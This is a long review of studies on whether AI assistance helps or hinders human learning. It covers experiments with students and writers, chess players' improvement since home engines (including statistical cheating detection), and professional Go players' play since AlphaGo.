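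Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for that share and for initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. This supports Yao's view that effort matters more than the amount of AI use, although people again chose how much effort to make. An earlier puzzle study by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that heavy AI users fell behind comparable people, while light users did about as well as people without AI.

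### Where AI users learned more

Two careful experiments found the opposite effect. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping text short and easy to read. Some practised by rewriting a cover letter alone, some with an AI tool that rewrote it using the same principles, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

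People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), and the advantage was just as large a day later (d = 0.41). They had also put less effort into practising, with about a quarter as many keystrokes and slightly less time. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone.

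Practising without AI was a weak comparison, because a day later the people who had done it wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. They had received no feedback on their letters, and deliberate practice requires feedback. Lira and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 2,997 people, some of whom received personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group still scored slightly higher than the group with editors (d = 0.20), but the scores measured how well people followed the five principles that the tool was built to apply. When other people judged which applicants they would interview, letters from the two groups did equally well.

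In a final experiment, people who read a letter the AI had rewritten, instead of practising further, improved as much as people who had practised with the tool. For cover letters, this counts against Yao's assumption that skill requires effort. However, the readers had already taken the lesson and rewritten a letter for the initial test, so they knew what to look for.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. On a test immediately afterwards, the AI group got 63% of the questions right and the other group got 56% (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations).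 A week later, on a new test without any help, the AI group was still 0.27 standard deviations ahead.

Students who could use AI also cheated more on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the difference. A more likely cause is how they spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. Outside a laboratory, students might use the time they save for something else, and Contractor and Reyes say their results do not show that AI will raise learning overall.

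The researchers also used an AI model to sort the students' chats. About half of the students who used AI had it explain things or otherwise worked with it, and about a third had it do the work for them. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays that day, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had not had AI. On a knowledge test that week, students who had worked with AI scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without access, and those who had delegated scored 0.19 higher. These estimates are too imprecise to show that delegating led to less knowledge, and the students in this study had also chosen how to use AI.

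### Answers, hints and examples

André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (2025) used a much longer delay. Students learned about AI and machine learning with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others.

| Experiment | Help from the AI | When the test took place | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
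| Bastani and colleagues | Answers on request | Later exam | 17% lower than without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints only | Later exam | About the same as without AI |
| *AI-Enabled Chess Training* | Alerts, with or without best moves on request | After 12 weeks | Gain of 30% with the button, 64% without |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations | Same session | 17% lower than without AI |
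| Liu and colleagues | Answers on request | Same session | 6 to 17 percentage points lower than without AI |
| Lira and colleagues | A rewritten example | Same session and next day | Higher than practising alone |
| Contractor and Reyes | Anything the student asked for | Same session and a week later | Higher than without AI |
| *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* | ChatGPT for studying | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower than without AI |

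The delay before the test does not explain why the results differ. People who had used AI did worse in some tests given within minutes and in one given after 45 days. They did better in other tests given within minutes, after a day and after a week. The experiments that tested people twice found similar differences both times, at least over periods of up to a few weeks.

Control over access seems to matter more. The groups in the chess experiment differed only in that control, and players who could ask for the best move learned less. Hamsa Bastani suggests making people wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests, but the chess experiment tested neither. Contractor and Reyes's students had unrestricted access and learned more, so it is not always harmful.

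The results seem to depend on whether AI did the part of the task that the test later measured. The fraction test required the same calculations that the assistant had done during practice, and the Trio quiz was about code that the assistant could write. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI helped students write an essay, but the knowledge test was about facts and mechanisms, which students could read about in any time they saved on writing. Similarly, a fan-fiction writer who has AI correct their spelling might have more time to work on plot, and would be worse off only if they later needed to spell without help.

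An example can teach people when it shows them how to do the next one themselves. Readers can copy the short, clear paragraphs in a good cover letter, but the answer 7/12 shows them almost nothing about how to subtract fractions. Worked solutions fall in between because they show each step. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study of 274 people learning mathematics, those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for people without help.

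Even very strong players can learn from examples. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four chess grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied solutions from DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program AlphaZero, and then tried more puzzles alone. All four found AlphaZero's preferred move more often afterwards. The largest gain was from 0% to 42%, and the smallest was from 38% to 44%. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. A move that AlphaZero prefers is also not necessarily the most useful one against a human opponent.

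AI can also help people learn without giving them answers, hints or examples. The Bastanis and their colleagues ran a high-school Python course in which an AI tutor chose the order and difficulty of each student's practice problems. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who worked through the same problems in a fixed order. Online communities have long used graded puzzles and rated problems in a similar way.

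All of these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways, such as the participants' age, motivation and payment. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that combined earlier studies, found no significant difference in results by subject, type of task, type of test or length of study. Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They note that losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for learners, and gains where it coached them. A proper test of these explanations would randomly assign learners from the same group to receive answers, hints or worked examples, keep practice time equal, and then test everyone on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

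### From weeks to years

The longest study of individual learners was observational. Strömberg and colleagues followed more than 26,000 secondary-school students in a county in central China for 30 months, while the share who said they used AI rose from almost nothing to about 80%. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in each student's results after starting with changes among students who had not yet started. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Entrance-exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, though the full decline took about two years to appear.

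Among students who spent the same amount of time on homework, AI users did as well on exams as other students and got better homework marks. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. Both patterns would appear if AI did harm by replacing practice, but also if students who were losing interest in school turned to AI and did less homework. In that case, AI use would be partly a symptom of their loss of interest. The method assumes that students who started using AI would otherwise have developed like those who had not, and students reported their starting dates from memory.

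The students had strong reasons to practise, since the entrance exams decide which high school or university they can attend. In Yao's model, a valuable prize for unaided performance should keep people practising. The prize evidently was not enough for many of these students, perhaps because they did not notice the harm. The Decoder reports that students often took the mental effort of working alone as a sign that they were learning badly. A student whose entrance exam is two years away also gets a less clear warning than a chess player who loses to a weaker opponent at next month's tournament.

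Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They conclude from 3.2 million learning interactions that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Comparisons across years cannot fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in schools, but both large studies found less time spent on practice.

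People can belong to an online community for decades, and their habits may change a lot in that time. The chess players' requests for help more than doubled in 12 weeks, so the experiment may have ended before their use of it levelled off. In a longer experiment, they might also have tired of the help button after losing enough games to human opponents. In the Chinese study, the estimated harm fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests students or teachers adapted to some extent.

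Short experiments also miss AI's effect on whether people stay or leave. The chess players had payments and coaches to keep them going, but a member of an online club can quit if AI help makes winning feel empty. AI could also keep beginners who would otherwise have given up in frustration. Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed learning more with AI, while many of the chess players felt less of a sense of accomplishment. A tool that reduced learning per hour by 10% but doubled people's hours of practice would leave them more skilled after several years.

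Nearly all the participants were learning something new or still improving. The experiments therefore test whether AI slows skill formation, but they provide little evidence about skill loss among existing experts. The best-known evidence on that comes from doctors. The researchers also didn't have AI users practise without it for several months to see whether they caught up. The models by Lambiotte and by Park and colleagues predict very different outcomes in that case. The chess players' deficit lasted at least a few weeks, but that is too short a period to distinguish slow recovery from none.

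The experiments also randomised individuals while the people around them stayed the same, so they cannot show what members of a forum lose when others start asking AI instead. Measuring this would require randomising whole communities. The nearest evidence here comes from students who reviewed each other's work. PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* reports that after researchers withdrew AI help from some students, those students wrote shorter and less relevant reviews than students who still had it. This shows that they had not learned to match the AI-assisted reviews, but without a group that never had AI, it does not show that their reviewing had got worse.

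Chess players have had strong engines at home for about twenty years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted. Their games and ratings are on record, but nobody randomly assigned players to use an engine or go without one.

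## Chess players before and after strong engines

Chess players can use an engine to play practice games at a suitable strength, review finished games, or prepare openings. In a review, the engine scores every move and shows what it would have played instead. To prepare, a player usually looks through an opponent's past games for an opening the opponent often chooses, has the engine find a strong reply that the opponent has probably never faced, and memorises the moves that could follow. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports that this work changed in 2020, when much better free engines came out. Players had sometimes doubted an engine's judgement, especially in slow strategic positions, but since then they have been able to assume that its move is best and spend their time understanding why.

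Players may not use engines during a tournament game. When their memorised moves run out, often because an opponent plays something unexpected, both players have to think for themselves. The ban also gives researchers millions of games in which to study unaided play.

### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

Companies began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977. Soviet players could hardly get them until the late 1980s, a delay INSEAD Knowledge attributes to microchip shortages. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to test whether the machines helped people improve, analysing half a million tournament games by more than 20,000 players.

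The study compares how much Western and Soviet players improved over the same period. If Western players gained 30 rating points and Soviet players gained 20, for example, the estimated effect of chess computers would be 10 points, assuming that both groups would otherwise have improved equally. If the computers caused the difference, Soviet players should catch up once they get them too. The results fit this prediction. Western players gained ground from 1977, and Soviet players regained some of it from 1989.

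The assumption is open to doubt because Bobby Fischer's world title in 1972 had made chess more popular in the West, and from 1989 Soviet players could travel more freely, play abroad and emigrate. In a March 2023 draft with a larger sample, Gaessler and Piezunka report two results that greater popularity or freedom to travel would probably not have produced. Early chess computers were better opponents for someone playing White, and players with access to them improved more with White than with Black. Also, only players weaker than the machines available at the time improved.

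Chess computers helped players with few chess events nearby more than players with many, and weaker players more than stronger ones, so the range of skill narrowed. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they no longer needed tournaments for practice. This may have hurt other players by leaving them fewer opponents at local clubs.

Players who had trained with computers were worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. Computers don't make the careless mistakes that people make when they are tired or distracted, so these players had less practice at spotting them. Gaessler and Piezunka recommend training with both machines and people.

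Someone who plays against a computer still has to find every move themselves, so this is complement use. The result doesn't show what happens when the computer also supplies moves on request, as it did in the chess-club experiment.

### Move quality over four decades

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) measured how well leading players chose their moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they took the 20 highest-rated players of any age, the 20 highest-rated under 20, and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to assess 11.6 million moves, half by these players and half by their opponents.

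An engine's scores, unlike ratings, can show whether all players have improved, but they need careful interpretation. A move that gives away two pawns' worth of advantage is a serious blunder in an even position, but it may not matter if the player is a queen ahead. Bilalić and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a score called accuracy, which depends on how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning. A game of perfect moves scores 100%. They left out the first ten moves, which players at this level often know by heart, and everything after move 60.

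The top 20 played at about the same level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The juniors improved abruptly around 1999. By then home computers had become useful opponents for them, but the internet had also given them easy access to other people's games, and the researchers cannot separate the two causes. Players were also becoming grandmasters younger. Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months, set in 1958, lasted until 1991, but by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

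Accuracy among the top 20 rose with the strength of the best available engine (correlation 0.75). This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two numbers that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Bilalić and colleagues found that the top 20 chose the engine's top-ranked move only about 2% more often in 2010 than in 1995. They contrast this with a rise of more than 8% that Strittmatter and colleagues found among world champions and their opponents. That study scored more than 24,000 games with an older version of Stockfish and also left out memorised moves, according to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition*.

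Engines based on neural networks, which spread from 2018, brought no visible improvement among the top 20 players. Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, called the neural-network engine AlphaZero his "hero" and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but his moves were slightly less accurate in that period than in 2012 and 2013. Top players had little room to improve, as some had already averaged 97% accuracy over a year. Accuracy fell among both top players and juniors in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest this may be due to shorter time limits and to playing from home during the pandemic.

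Among the top 20 players, accuracy did not show the decline that should have appeared well before 2020 if years of training with engines made players worse at thinking for themselves. But this is weak evidence against harm, because anyone whose play suffered from relying on an engine would drop out of the top 20 and be replaced. The number of rated players has also grown enormously, which would raise the standard of the top 20 even if the typical player had got worse.

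### More draws at the same ratings

Draws offer some evidence of how strong ordinary tournament players are, because strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do. Ben-Moshe and Genesove analysed 3.9 million games played in person between March 2015 and November 2023. About 24% were draws before the pandemic and about 28% after it. Ratings barely changed, with the median falling from 1,951 to 1,928.

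For example, two players rated 2,000 would each have won about 35% of their games against the other before the pandemic and drawn 30%. Afterwards, each would have won 32.5% and drawn 35%. Since a draw counts as half a point, each player's expected score was 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 before and 0.325 + 0.175 = 0.5 after. Neither would gain rating points, even though their results now look like those of stronger players.

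After the pandemic, players rated 2,000 won, lost and drew about as often as players rated 2,144 had before it. Players rated 1,700 had results like those of players previously rated 1,906. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think most players may have improved, and weaker players the most. The timing fits the release of Stockfish 12 in September 2020. Stockfish is a free engine that runs on an ordinary laptop. Version 12 was the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, and it was roughly 130 points stronger than the previous version.

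Draws became more common even between the same two players with the same one as White, so newcomers cannot explain the whole increase. Players also changed rank no more than usual. If only some of them had benefited from better engines, those players should have overtaken the rest. The median rating fell by only 23 points, and it would have fallen much further if ratings had simply lost value while everyone played as before.

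Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves or on who used engines. Players may instead have become more cautious during the long break, or improved because they played more online during lockdowns. The comparison with higher-rated players also predicts wins and losses well, but this adds little evidence because every game is a win, a loss or a draw, and expected scores hardly changed. A formula that predicts draws will therefore predict wins and losses almost automatically.

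Researchers could settle much of this by using an engine to score the moves of the same pairs of players before and after 2020. If the moves were no better after 2020, the extra draws would probably reflect caution. Top players' accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, which is a reason to run this test before concluding that everyone improved.

### Who asks for analysis

Some players use engines far more than others, even if most have benefited from them. Lichess, the free chess site, lets anyone have Stockfish analyse a finished game. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied about 52,000 Lichess players. The site shows that someone has requested an analysis but not who, so the study used games against bots (programs with their own accounts on the site), where the human player almost certainly made the request. It covered 403,010 of these games, with up to 50 per player.

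Players had about 21% of their wins analysed but only 11% of their losses, although players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that analysing losses improved later play and analysing wins made it worse.

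The uncorrected figures in the revised paper still show this pattern, but the effects are tiny. Each analysed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in later accuracy, and each analysed win with an equal fall. Ten analysed losses would correspond to a rise of half a point, while accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Riedl and Bogert suggest that players who replay their wins may be enjoying them more than studying them. This could explain why analysing wins doesn't help, but it explains less convincingly why later play gets worse. Ordinary changes in form could produce the same pattern, because players collect analysed wins during good runs and analysed losses during bad ones, then return to their usual level.

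Motivated players may also request more analysis and improve faster for other reasons. To separate these effects, Riedl and Bogert looked for factors that affect whether players use the feature but are unrelated to their motivation. They chose whether a player had used it before and how many games other players had analysed that day. After this correction, analysing games had no effect on later accuracy, whether the player had won or lost them. In the revised paper, they therefore conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the feature.

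This correction is not entirely convincing either, because players choose when to first try the feature, and keen players probably try it sooner. The study also covers a short part of most players' time in chess. Those who reached 50 games against bots took an average of 53 days. The evidence suggests that optional analysis makes little difference over that time, but it provides little information about players who study their losses for years.

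Riedl and Bogert also report that AI analysis widens the gap between strong and weak players. For each game analysed, accuracy rose by 0.037 points among the stronger half of players and by 0.021 among the weaker half. These figures are not corrected for motivation. If analysis has no effect of its own, the stronger players would have pulled ahead without it. In the chess-computer study, by contrast, access to a machine narrowed the gap. That study compared people who could get a machine with people who couldn't, at a time when practice opponents were scarce. Lichess players all have the same free analysis and can find an opponent at any hour, but they differ in how they use them.

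Players who take advice from the same engine may also start to play alike. Riedl and Bogert tested this with 42 updates to Lichess, comparing the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each one. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates related to analysis and rose by 0.19 after other updates. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

There are several reasons for caution about this result. Riedl and Bogert counted an update as related to AI if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a rough guide to whether it changed how people used the engine. Updates came about every three weeks, so the periods around them often overlap. They describe the measure as covering the whole site, but they left out days with fewer than 100 games. Lichess hosts about three million games a day, so the measure presumably covers only games against bots. They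 also acknowledge that players may be converging on openings that really are better.

*Where AI Is A Game Changer*, a seminar abstract on the spread of chess computers, reports that players with access to them used more diverse moves and tried new strategies in important games. Even so, players as a group could become more alike if they all learn the same new openings from engines. Opponents can prepare for popular openings, though, so players have a reason to surprise them, which limits this convergence to some extent.

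### Engines during play

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to consult engines. A person can rarely improve on the engine's move. Riedl and Bogert give Stockfish 16 a rating of 3,641 and Carlsen a peak rating of 2,882. By Elo's formula, Carlsen would score about 12 points in 1,000 games against the engine. Players who use engines can still decide which positions to aim for and which lines the engine should examine for longer, but these decisions require different skills from calculating moves at the board.

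*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional tournaments, engine tournaments and "centaur" tournaments, where a person and an engine work together. It found that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Contests that allow engines therefore lack the reward for unaided skill that keeps people practising in Yao's model, but most chess tournaments still ban engines.

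The ban is much harder to enforce online, where nobody can check what else is on a player's screen. Accusations of cheating are frequent even in tournaments with small prizes. Investigators can look for statistical evidence using models like the one in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, which gives every legal move a probability based on strong engines' evaluations. They can then compare these probabilities with the moves a player chose.

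If a model predicts that an honest player will choose the engine's top-ranked move half the time, the player should match the engine on about 100 of the 200 moves in five 40-move games. The standard deviation would be about 7, and an honest player would have about a 1 in 75,000 chance of reaching 130 matches. A site that checked a million honest players would still find about 13 of them at or above that level, so a score that looks like strong evidence of cheating can come from an honest player.

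Occasional cheating is harder to detect. A player who consults the engine on only three moves per game would make, on average, 107 or 108 matches, which many honest players also reach. Yet three good moves at critical moments can decide a game. Such cheating could also distort Riedl and Bogert's accuracy scores, because a player who secretly started using an engine would appear to have improved.

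## Professional Go since AlphaGo

Researchers can date the arrival of superhuman engines more precisely in Go than in chess. Go programs played at an amateur level until AlphaGo's win in 2016, and DeepMind did not release AlphaGo to players. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang et al., 2023) reports that professionals could first train with a program stronger than themselves in February 2017, when the developer of the program Leela adopted methods similar to AlphaGo's. According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), professionals in South Korea now mostly use a later program, KataGo. They are not allowed to consult it during a match, so their game records show unaided performance.

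In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of the grid. Stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few extra points for moving second. Play usually begins in the corners, where professionals know hundreds of standard sequences that give both sides roughly equal positions. After that, players must keep deciding whether to spend a move making a group safe or leave it at risk and play somewhere more valuable.

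### Better moves, mainly in the opening

Shin and colleagues scored professionals' moves from 1950, the year Scientific American gives for the modern rules, to 2021. For each of the 5.8 million moves, KataGo chose the move it would have played and estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's. This took 10,000 simulated positions per move, or 58 billion in all. The researchers then calculated

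decision quality = 100 − (W₁ − W₂),

where W₁ is the percentage chance of winning after KataGo's move and W₂ the chance after the player's. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player scores 97.

Move quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, that adds up to about 18 percentage points that a player no longer loses. The researchers examined only the first 60 moves of each game because Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, had found that players learned from AI mostly in that part of the game. The measured rise therefore covers only the opening and the first fights, and a game can last more than 200 moves.

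Choi and colleagues looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. They used another engine, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, about 750,000 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before the release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points (about 30%) smaller, and the improvement grew with time.

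Part of the gain came from avoiding bad mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning fell by at least 10 percentage points from one of their moves to the next. Each player made roughly 16 such errors per 100 games in the opening, where they were already rare. That rate fell by a third, to about 11. The largest drop in a player's chance of winning during a game also shrank by 22%.

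The improvement faded as games went on. Players under 27 gained more than older ones, and this extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. These averages imply an extra gain of only about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because players are least certain there. A simpler explanation is that players can prepare for early positions at home because they recur often, while middle-game positions almost never do.

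Professionals of all strengths improved. The top tenth improved by up to 45% and the bottom fifth by up to 49%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been much lower.

Choi and colleagues had no records of who trained with an engine, and no comparison group of professionals who went without one. They infer that AI caused the improvement from its timing, from differences between groups, and from players increasingly choosing the engine's top move. They also checked for improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, and found none. This fits the evidence from early chess computers, which helped only players weaker than the machine.

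### Memorised moves and understood moves

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had only memorised engine moves. When they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, although 99% of games have reached a position not previously recorded by move 21.

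These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorising, but a position can be new as a whole and still contain a familiar corner. A player who has memorised an engine's sequence for that corner can use it in thousands of games that differ elsewhere. Players who study with an engine also see its second and third choices, which are nearly as good as the first but count as different moves. To separate memory from understanding, researchers could give professionals unfamiliar middle-game positions without standard corner sequences and compare their choices with those professionals made in similar positions before 2016.

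Shin and colleagues also recorded how early each game departed from all previous games in their database. This normally happens a little later each year because the database keeps growing, but after 2016 it suddenly began to happen earlier. Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best* puts the share of games with novel strategies at 63% in 2015 and 88% in 2018. Since nearly every game becomes new by move 21, these figures presumably count only games that became new very early.

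New moves also became better. Before superhuman engines, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, but afterwards it scored only about 0.09 points lower. Each game has at most one such move among the 60 examined, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could explain more if leaving familiar sequences early also improved later moves, but Shin and colleagues did not establish that it did.

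They also checked whether players had simply copied the new moves from engines. They added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself to the database and dated them just before 2016, so that repeating one of these openings would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But the added moves cover the openings of only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen during years of private study.

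All these scores have another weakness. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in Kowatek's report, people who train with machines will naturally play more moves that machines rate highly. Results against human opponents are a better test. Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated the gain at 2.4 percentage points and attributed about a fifth of it to better early moves. Many of the younger players were in their teens or early twenties and might have overtaken the older ones anyway. But the two groups' move quality had followed the same trend before Leela's release, so normal improvement with age is a less likely explanation for the better openings.

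### More connected fights

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* examines the middle of the game by measuring what Cerioli and colleagues call strategic tension. Tension is low when a player can deal with each fight separately and high when one move can change the outcome of several fights, for example by rescuing a group in one area while weakening an enemy group in another.

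To calculate a position's tension, the researchers had KataGo predict which player would end up owning each point on the board. They divided the board into groups of stones and contested areas, meaning patches of empty points that either player might still win. They then placed a test stone on a random empty point several times, recording how the predictions changed each time. The researchers linked two groups if their predictions tended to change together, and made the link stronger if the groups were close to each other or near capture. They linked groups to contested areas in a similar way. Tension is a single number calculated from all the links (the largest eigenvalue of the table of their strengths), and it grows when many groups and areas depend strongly on one another.

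Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in top tournament games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its pre-2008 level. Since 2016, professionals have kept almost as much tension on the board as Leela Zero does. They leave more fights unresolved than earlier professionals, who settled them sooner.

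AlphaGo cannot have caused the first eight years of this rise. Cerioli and colleagues note that it began around the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone, which chose moves by simulating many games. But those programs were too weak to teach professionals much, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit even from the 2015 version. Online play, larger game databases and more international competition are other possible causes. The sample also combines Japanese title matches with international cups, so a change in the mix of players could have contributed. If tension was already rising, some of the increase after 2016 might have happened without AI.

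Beginners' games have the most tension, even more than games of random moves, because beginners crowd their stones together and fight over all of them. Tension falls steadily as amateurs improve, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. Cerioli and colleagues therefore also compared how far apart successive moves were and how many stones players captured. On these measures, modern professionals are close to engines and far from beginners, which the researchers interpret as a sign of whole-board coordination.

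That interpretation is plausible, but modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than professionals did before 2016, and more stones are captured in their games. All three features are much more pronounced in beginners' games. The improvement in professionals' move quality suggests that they are not simply playing more roughly, but it comes mostly from the opening, whereas tension peaks in the middle of the game. The two findings together therefore do not establish that professionals handle complicated fights better than they used to.

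In evenly balanced positions, people's error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while tournament engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to create the kinds of positions that engines create, but these positions are still harder for them to play than for an engine. Researchers could test whether professionals have become better at playing them by comparing error rates before and after 2016 in positions with the same tension and move number.

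### New openings, but fewer of them

Professionals broke with tradition after 2016, but largely in the same direction. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total before engines and as much as 37% soon afterwards. The most popular new pattern, almost unknown before 2017, reached a share of 18.7%.

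The researchers also calculated a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares. It equals the chance that two patterns picked at random will be the same, which rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because a pattern that nobody played in 2015 is new compared with earlier games even if half the profession plays it in 2018. The new patterns leave the two sides more evenly matched than the old ones did, so players had a good reason to switch. It is harder to say what they lost. Professionals who no longer play the old patterns may forget how to answer them, but that matters only if an opponent plays them again.

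Convergence was strongest among the best players. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that only a very strong player can understand a new pattern without an explanation and continue correctly after it. This is consistent with their earlier finding that weaker professionals improved slightly more, since weaker players had more mistakes to remove and could do so without adopting the newest patterns as fully.

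Players now spend less of their thinking time on standard patterns, which they prepare at home, and more on later fights that no engine has analysed for them. This is one way simplification could help them build skill, but the small gains after move 30 suggest that any benefit has been modest so far.

Over a longer period, the effect of AI on openings looks less dramatic. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. To measure variety, Beheim calculated an effective number of openings,

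D = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of games that begin with a given opening and the sum runs over all openings. If players choose equally between two openings, D is 2. If 90% choose one and 10% the other, D is only about 1.4.

Variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. As variety declined before 2012, players went from competing in many small groups to competing in a few large ones. Players can therefore come to play more alike without AI, perhaps because ideas spread quickly through a well-connected community.

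Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. The rate of change jumped in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo. The mix had stabilized, but players had not necessarily gone back to the old openings. The first two moves also contain much less information than an eight-move corner pattern. They show where players put their first stones, and most professionals had agreed on that long ago, with eight openings covering 90% of the games in the database. AI could greatly change what follows in each corner while barely affecting these choices.

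### What professionals say about studying with AI

At first, some professionals felt that AlphaGo had widened their choices. One player quoted by Google DeepMind (2017) said AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free". DeepMind had an interest in publishing such comments, but they are consistent with the burst of new openings that followed.

By 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's feature *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, training had shifted to reproducing AI's moves as closely as possible instead of inventing new ones, even when players did not understand the moves they copied. One professional says in the feature that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive.

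Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, plays the engine's top move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% among professionals, according to Live in the Future. Even Shin therefore plays a different move most of the time. The higher rate is not proof that copying the engine made Shin stronger, since a stronger player will find more of the best moves with or without its help. Shin describes the daily work with KataGo as "almost like an ascetic practice" and spends it rearranging stones to work out why the engine recommends a move, which is complement use in Yao's terms.

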